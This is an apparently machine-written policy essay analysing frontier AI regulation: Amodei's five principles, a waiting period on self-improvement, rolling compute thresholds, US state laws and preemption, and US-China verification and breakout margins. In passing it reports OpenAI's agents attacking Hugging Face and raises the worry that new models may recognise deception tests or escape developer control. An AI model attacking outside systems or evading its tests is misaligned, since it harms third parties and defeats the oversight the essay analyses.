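The most ambitious recent proposal from a frontier developer's chief executive would widen several parts of the regime at once. In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law for frontier companies only, based on five principles. Diario TI and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describe them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
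2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
4. A company could not use a much more capable model to improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would have a narrow exemption.
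5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and would have an agency such as CAISI set the levels.

The first two principles extend the regime to earlier stages and strengthen the government's powers, and the fifth would give the regime a trigger that changes as models improve. But Amodei proposes no values for the capability levels. Until someone does, nobody can tell when, or whether, the fifth principle would stop a model.

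Zvi supports much of this but doubts that it would force companies to do anything. He wants independent audits of the risk assessments, but he can't see how a law could describe an assessment that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Outsiders might notice that a company was ignoring the purpose of the assessment and still be unable to stop it. He says the major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also thinks embedded evaluators have received less access than promised, partly because companies have intellectual property to protect.

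Amodei proposes giving the regulator the power to block a model. This answers Zvi's concern about consequences only if the regulator must use that power or at least explain why it hasn't. A law could require the regulator to publish a decision within, say, 14 days of a failed test.

Critics in the industry worry that the regulator would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He calls the plan "Skynet with a press office" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He also argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

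The first complaint is fair, because under the proposal a single agency might set the capability levels, extend the waits and block training. A captured or vindictive agency could do a lot of damage with those powers. Court review, deadlines and more than one licensed tester would reduce the danger. The law would exempt companies that aren't at the frontier, so the complaint about newcomers is weaker for a start-up like Argil than for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would take on all the duties just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

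Sacks made a broader version of this charge in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News also reports a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the debate over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. Public debate makes capture harder but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic had circulated its October draft bill privately, and the public learned what it said only through a leak.

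### What a 60-to-90-day wait would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. The wait doesn't depend on a test for danger, so a regulator could use it even while tests for loss of control are poor. The regulator would still have to decide which models are "much more capable" than the last.

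In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would delay it by 37. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 60-day wait adds about two days of delay for each day of waiting. If that ratio held, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for every new AI model.

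The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do 40 days' worth of work with the new one, so they would lose 20 days. Over six generations of models, they would lose 120 days, even though the waits add up to 360. If each new model instead made research four times as fast, they would lose 45 days per wait, or 270 in total. The rule therefore slows development more when self-improvement is faster, which is when slowing it matters most.

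This is a rough sketch, and the forecast depends on assumptions nobody can yet test. But the sketch suggests that the wait does more to give people time to inspect models than to postpone superintelligence. Sixty days of tests on each new model could be valuable even if they delayed superintelligence by only four months, as long as a bad test result extended the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's own trial is hopelessly short. Even if every 14-day wait stopped all research, the waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but now says he should have written 85 and that the only safe choice is to stop. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO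 Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

Competition helps explain why the trial is shorter than the proposed law. Constantin reports that, the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its Gemini models' progress. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose much of its lead, which is a reason to require the wait by law.

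A developer could try to avoid a legal wait by improving its models in small steps. Ten updates that each made a model 7% better would roughly double its ability, but each update might be too small to count as a much more capable model. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that completed a wait. It should also cover checkpoints saved before training ends, so that developers can't use unfinished models for the same work.

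### Rolling compute thresholds

A different plan would limit the size of training runs and raise the limit on a fixed schedule. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would give every frontier company the same yearly cycle:

1. Developers give the regulator a plan for each training run, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop.
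2. On January 1, the regulator raises the limit, and developers can start training larger models.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived at the same time.
4. It tests them until December 31, and may let rival companies try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour.
5. Models that pass can go on sale. Safety researchers spend the next year studying them and designing new tests.
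6. If no model passes, the next increase waits until one does.

Under the plan, the limit rises every January unless all the latest models have failed, so widening depends on both a date and evidence that the mechanism works. The plan also gives companies less reason to rush, because a model that arrives in February gets no advantage over one that arrives in June. Because the regulator allows somewhat larger runs each year, computing power doesn't pile up unused until someone can make a sudden leap.

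The plan also narrows automatically. Developers could train models as large as those from two or three generations back without any oversight, so a hostile regulator could delay a company but not blacklist it permanently. This protection is useful, but it relies on size as a measure of danger. Suppose the limit triples every year, and better methods also triple what developers get from each operation. After two years, a model at the original limit would be about as capable as one nine times larger built with the old methods, and nobody would have to check it. And if an old model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still do so after the limit rose.

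The proposal says it doesn't deal directly with dangerous behaviour during training, or with gains from giving a finished model more time to reason. One commenter worried that a company could use better algorithms to build a far more efficient model, then keep it for internal use without submitting it. The commenter also expected the regulator to halt progress indefinitely as models approached superintelligence, because every model would then be at least somewhat dangerous.

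The plan's most important assumption is that tests designed using one generation of models will work on the next. This is plausible for hacking, where testers can build networks that are harder to break into, but much less certain for deception, since a new generation may be the first to recognise the tests. A regulator could keep the yearly schedule but set the limits by capability, as Amodei proposes, and use training size only to decide which models to test.

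### Three state laws in sequence

American states have already built on a first step, although none planned the sequence. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose information about new models and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical disclosure rules but also lets a state agency write some further ones. Illinois has passed a law with similar disclosure rules that will also require independent audits from 2028.

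| Law | In force from | What it adds to the sequence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | A way to require useful detail |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Some power for an agency to write rules | The federal government's resources and reach |
| Illinois's law | Audits from 2028 | Independent audits | Explicit power to write rules for auditors |

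*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Acting early might lock in bad rules, and acting late might leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to manage their own risks but makes them disclose evidence that others can check. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still saw three gaps. The state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation, has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and has no answer yet to recursive self-improvement.

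Early experience suggests that the first gap is serious. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. Counting published frameworks would show good compliance even if the frameworks contained little evidence. Expansion conditions should therefore measure the quality of disclosures, for instance by asking outside experts whether they could use them to check a company's main safety claims.

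Illinois's audits are meant to fix this problem, but they could create another. The companies will pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. The law requires them to follow generally accepted standards, although the field barely has any. Bullock thinks Illinois can't run a complex audit programme for technology companies based in other states, and that New York would face practical and constitutional limits if it tried to regulate Californian software companies closely.

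The sequence is still decent evidence that a first step can lead to a second. New York and Illinois copied much of California's approach, and a federal draft took some of its disclosure rules almost word for word. But the states have mainly improved detection, and none of the three laws resembles a full detection-and-pause mechanism. Moving from audits to pauses would be much harder, because a company loses far more from a pause than from a report.

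### How preemption can turn a first step into a ceiling

Congress could end this sequence by passing a law that overrides the states. The clearest example is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by then, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written.

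The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year and make it a regulator separate from NIST. CAISI would license outside auditors, who would regularly check how developers manage catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks, a power California lacks. One serious weakness is that a developer might be able to hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the recommendations.

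In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after a model's release would survive. But Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. He cites a case about California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely raised pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state rule on releasing chatbots might fall if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

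The draft would therefore override more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly cancel parts of Texas's and Colorado's AI laws, and might cancel state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots. He worries most about laws that states haven't written yet. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, it would have blocked new state rules on AI development through 2029. Illinois's audits could not have started on time, whether or not the federal ones were ready.

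After that, the ceiling could last for political reasons. A state can usually pass a law with simple majorities and its governor's signature, but a bill in Congress normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Companies that had adapted to the federal rules would have little reason to support stricter ones, and they would lobby to renew the preemption before it expired. Three years is also long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double nine times, if it doubles every four months.

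Supporters of one national rule have some good arguments. Bullock himself says that the federal government has far more money, expertise and capacity to regulate than any state, and needs to start building its technical expertise now. Technology groups complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Fifty definitions of a serious incident could also waste safety staff's time without making anyone safer.

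A federal law may also need preemption to pass. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Trahan accepted broad preemption in exchange for federal oversight. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says some members of Congress are reluctant to vote for a bill that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or federal level. He also points out that federal rules already override state ones on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Zvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that Anthropic's October draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that the company says should come first.

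That draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main duties in the three state laws. Bullock, whom Zvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says it also gave federal officials almost no power to write new rules, while the FRONTIER Act gives them a great deal. Overriding state rules while giving federal officials so little power is the combination most likely to create a ceiling, because neither the states nor the agency could add anything without another act of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, warns that such a bill could close off stronger regulation at a time when it looks unusually possible.

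Cimino promised to revise the section on preemption. Amodei goes further in his November essay, arguing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (reported in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Zvi agrees on both points.

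People who oppose broad preemption disagree about which state laws Congress should be able to override. Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules on frontier disclosure, incidents and audits, as long as the federal versions were robust. He thinks it makes no political sense to give up popular child safety laws for a bill that doesn't protect children. Zvi would rather let Congress override the states on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, and allow at most the narrowest preemption on frontier risks. Zvi's priority seems right for a regime that is meant to grow, because states may need to respond to dangers that Congress hasn't yet considered. But a law on Bullock's terms would probably be easier to pass.

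A compromise could make preemption depend on what the federal government has done. A state audit rule would lapse only after CAISI had licensed auditors and completed its first audits, and would come back into force if CAISI stopped. States could still cover anything the federal law left out, such as internal use. Companies would then have a reason to help the federal regulator get started, since they could escape the state audit rule only once federal audits were working.

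## Extending the regime to other countries

A national pause does not stop developers abroad, so it can delay the first dangerous model by at most about the country's lead over its closest foreign rival. Suppose American companies are about to build such a model and their closest foreign rival is four months behind. If all the American companies paused for three months, the first dangerous model would arrive three months later. If they paused for a year, the rival would build one after four months, and the remaining eight months of the pause would add no further delay.

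The rival may also slow down when the leader stops, because it can no longer train on the outputs of new American models. If a third of its speed came from this kind of copying, progress that would have taken it four months would take six.

### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, UK AISI put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that Chinese models are about six months behind.

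These figures agree fairly well, but testers can compare only the models they can access. If an American company has a much better model that only its own staff use, the real gap is larger, though a Chinese company could be hiding one too. A lag in hacking is also weak evidence about any lag in biology. And none of the estimates measures how fast a rival would progress without a leader to copy. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China about 15%, according to data in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power might match a known result within months but take much longer to go beyond it.

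The open-weight estimate matters even if no government is racing. If American officials paused a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, a model with similar abilities might be available to download about four months later. Officials would need to use that time to prepare other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Allies first, then China

Amodei proposes widening the regime in a similar order, though he says the steps needn't happen strictly in sequence. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law restricts such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He calls the goal "pacing the frontier", by which he means giving developers time to make their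 models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. His essay links to an open letter with the same title, which can show public support for pacing but doesn't give governments a way to check each other's compliance.

America's allies do little frontier development, but they control parts of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so they are much easier to track than most weapons components. Allies also have data centres that a developer could use to escape a pause at home. Gomes cites a count of 101 public cloud regions with AI chips, 52 of them outside the United States and China.

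Starting with allies would let inspectors practise in countries that have little reason to cheat. But it would leave out China, whose absence would weaken an American pause more than any other country's, and Chinese leaders might see a system limited to democracies as a plan to keep China behind. Talks with China should therefore start before the allied system is complete.

Countries with few chips of their own also need a reason to join. Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering an alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and downloaded models that nobody monitors. Members of an agreement could offer these countries cheap access to monitored cloud computing, much as nuclear treaties offer help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. This wouldn't persuade people who want to avoid monitoring, but it would leave inspectors with fewer users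 to worry about.

### What each side would have to verify

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would want to know where the other's advanced chips were and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden run. Each would also need a way to find secret data centres and to check that a paused model wasn't still in internal use. Neither would want inspectors to learn how its models worked.

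In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop any training run above a set size. They compare it to a tax system, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Under the proposal, governments would agree on a limit, chips or their suppliers would block runs that exceeded it, and inspectors would examine the records.

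The limit would apply to computing power because inspectors can count it, while tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Better algorithms would gradually make the limit too high, so a panel would revise it. For example, if a new model matched an older one's test results with half the computing power, the panel might halve the limit.

Many of the measures come from earlier work at MIRI, whose researchers argue for a worldwide halt. They outline its technical basis in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a workshop paper they describe as preliminary.

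| Measure | How it would work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A government refuses to license sales of chips to certain buyers | In use, but smugglers get around them |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies find out who is really renting a large cluster | Partly in use, with no common international standard |
| Chip register | Owners report every sale and move of an advanced chip | Design |
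| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and examine records of their use | Nuclear inspectors do similar work, but no AI treaty provides for it |
| Caps built into chips | A chip counts its operations and stops at a limit | Design |
| Offline licensing | A chip stops working unless its owner gets a new licence code | Design |
| Fixed sets | A chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small preset group | Design |
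| Model locking | A chip runs only approved models | Design |

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some measures aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes. Such changes also wouldn't affect chips that companies already own, so an agreement would have to rely on inspections for those, at least until they wore out.

Large sites would need meters that record their computing use continuously and reveal any tampering, because an inspector who came once a month would probably miss a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposed thresholds of 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations for a training run. A cluster of that size would contain roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at 40% of its top speed, it could finish a 10²⁵-operation run in about three days.

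Smaller secret clusters are harder to find but also slower. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Under the same assumptions, those chips could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 55 days but would need 18 months for 10²⁶. Chip tracking is therefore more likely to stop a secret attempt to build the next frontier model than an attempt to reproduce an old one.

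Other countries' control of the supply chain will also weaken if China makes more of its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they are trying to build their own, though he thinks they are probably many years behind. Once China no longer depends on foreign suppliers, other countries can count its chips only if it lets them in.

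### How far below danger to set the limit

Even perfect inspections wouldn't help if the permitted level was just below the dangerous one, because a country that broke the agreement could close the gap before anyone reacted. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme addressed the same problem. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, a period known as its breakout time.

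Suppose other countries need three months to detect a secret AI project and two months to stop it, and want a margin of one month. The permitted level of capability must then be at least six months of progress below the dangerous level. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, six months is one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8. If models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, the limit should be about 57 hours.

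The table shows how the factor changes with slower detection or faster progress. Responding still takes two months and the margin is still one.

| Time to detect | Reserve needed | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.8 | 8 | 23 |
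| 12 months | 15 months | 13 | 32 | 181 |

Slow detection is a bigger problem when AI progress is fast. If detection took six months and task length doubled every two months, the limit would have to fall from 57 hours to about seven. Governments and companies therefore have a selfish reason to accept better inspections, which would let everyone use more capable models.

This calculation should use the violator's doubling time. A secret project with few chips might progress at only half the industry's speed. Six months of secret work would then equal three months of normal progress, and a factor of 1.7 would be enough. Strict limits on chips could thus allow a higher limit on models. But a violator could use the permitted models to speed up its research, so the more capable those models are, the less time inspectors have. Negotiators would therefore need to set the chip and model limits together.

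Governments might also find that existing models already exceed the limit. METR's middle estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was 71 hours, which is above the 57-hour limit. Its lowest estimate was 11.3 hours, and from there models would pass the limit around March 2027 at a four-month doubling time. If existing models do exceed it, governments would have to make companies withdraw models that customers use, and perhaps delete the weights. They couldn't do this for published weights, so the limit effectively can't be lower than the level of the best open-weight model.

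Some advocates want a reserve of two to three years because estimates of AI progress could be badly wrong. With a four-month doubling time, even two years is a factor of 64, which would put the limit at 2.5 hours, far below any of METR's estimates of what models could do in June. A reserve that large would undo years of progress, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to it before a disaster.

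A reserve helps only if other countries respond to a violation and the parties stay in the agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are a long way from limiting AI, but they are discussing its safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to continue these talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. Their two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly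 identical.

Bessent later said the talks should help both sides prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Sharing test methods may be the most useful of these for a future agreement, because two countries can't enforce the same trigger if they measure it differently.

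The channel could become an international detector, but most of its details are missing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the rules should require an alert as soon as an attack seems to come from an AI system, even if nobody has identified the system. OpenAI took nine days to trace that attack to its own agents. If a government had to warn the other side only once it knew which model was responsible, the warning would have come at least that late.

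Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

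Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance or what counts as a major military action. Checking would be very hard, since a human who approves every recommendation within a second is technically involved.

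Trade disputes could still derail this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and the Chinese government objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new controls as a test of the improved relationship. The United States is restricting chips to keep China behind while asking for its cooperation on safety, and Chinese officials may suspect that a chip register would mainly serve to hold China back.

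Progress may be slow, as it has been in military talks between the US and China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two armed forces are still finalising a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September visit. They have long experience of dangerous encounters at sea and in the air, yet officials still disagree about the terms. Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year.

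### A slowdown that needs no inspectors

One way to begin without inspectors is to limit something both sides can already see. Under the LessWrong proposal, every frontier company would delay its next major release by two weeks, then add another two weeks to the minimum gap after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 weeks. Over six releases, the delays would total 42 weeks. If any company cheated, the others could shorten their gaps again.

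The proposal also explains why a Chinese company might accept. It is already months behind, so a few extra weeks would hurt it relatively little, and it gains if the leaders slow down. The same reasoning makes the plan less attractive to the Americans, who have more to lose from a delay. They would need to believe that the extra testing time was worth giving up some of their lead.

But outsiders can't tell from public release dates how companies use their models internally. Companies could spend all 42 weeks using their new models to build better ones, so the plan might delay public access to AI without slowing its development. Like the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground, it would cover only what outsiders can observe. It could still be a useful first agreement if it included a date for starting talks on internal use.

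### Whether acting first helps or hurts

Opponents of a national mechanism say it would give away America's lead. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that keeping its laboratories at the frontier is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. A pause could also weaken America's negotiating position. A country with a four-month lead can offer to slow down in return for inspections, but once it has slowed down on its own, it has less to offer.

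This argument is serious, but Bessent overstates it. He claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A lead in models that developers can't control is also a poor defence.

The effect of a pause on America's lead over China depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the best American company is four months ahead of China and the second best is three months ahead. Pausing only the first company would cut the national lead by at most one month, because the second would carry on. If every American company stopped training for three months, the lead could fall to one month. A rule that made companies protect their weights before training more powerful models might even increase the lead, because foreign spies could steal less. The objection that a pause gives up the lead is therefore weak against a mechanism that pauses individual models,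 but much stronger against a general pause in training.

Supporters reply that a government can't credibly promise to stop training if it has no clear power over its own companies. The United States took Fable 5 offline with export rules that may not have applied to the model. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that an American president could stop a training run and keep it stopped if the company went to court. Negotiators would also need to know how China would enforce its side.

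A working national mechanism would also let American officials fix practical problems before asking China to accept the same system. They could try out a chip register and meters in American data centres, and find out how often the meters fail and how many company secrets inspectors see. None of this shows that China would agree. Xi's statement about human control suggests some interest, but it committed him to nothing that another country could check.

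Congress could reduce the conflict between these arguments by treating the two kinds of pause differently. Officials could pause an individual dangerous model whatever other countries did, while a general limit on training would start only when China accepted a matching limit and inspections. American negotiators would then have something to trade, and Chinese negotiators would know in advance exactly what they would get. China might never accept, so the law would need an exception for evidence that developers were about to lose control of their models. A stop under that exception might gain only four to seven months, the length of China's lag, but a model that escaped its developer's control would endanger the leading country too.
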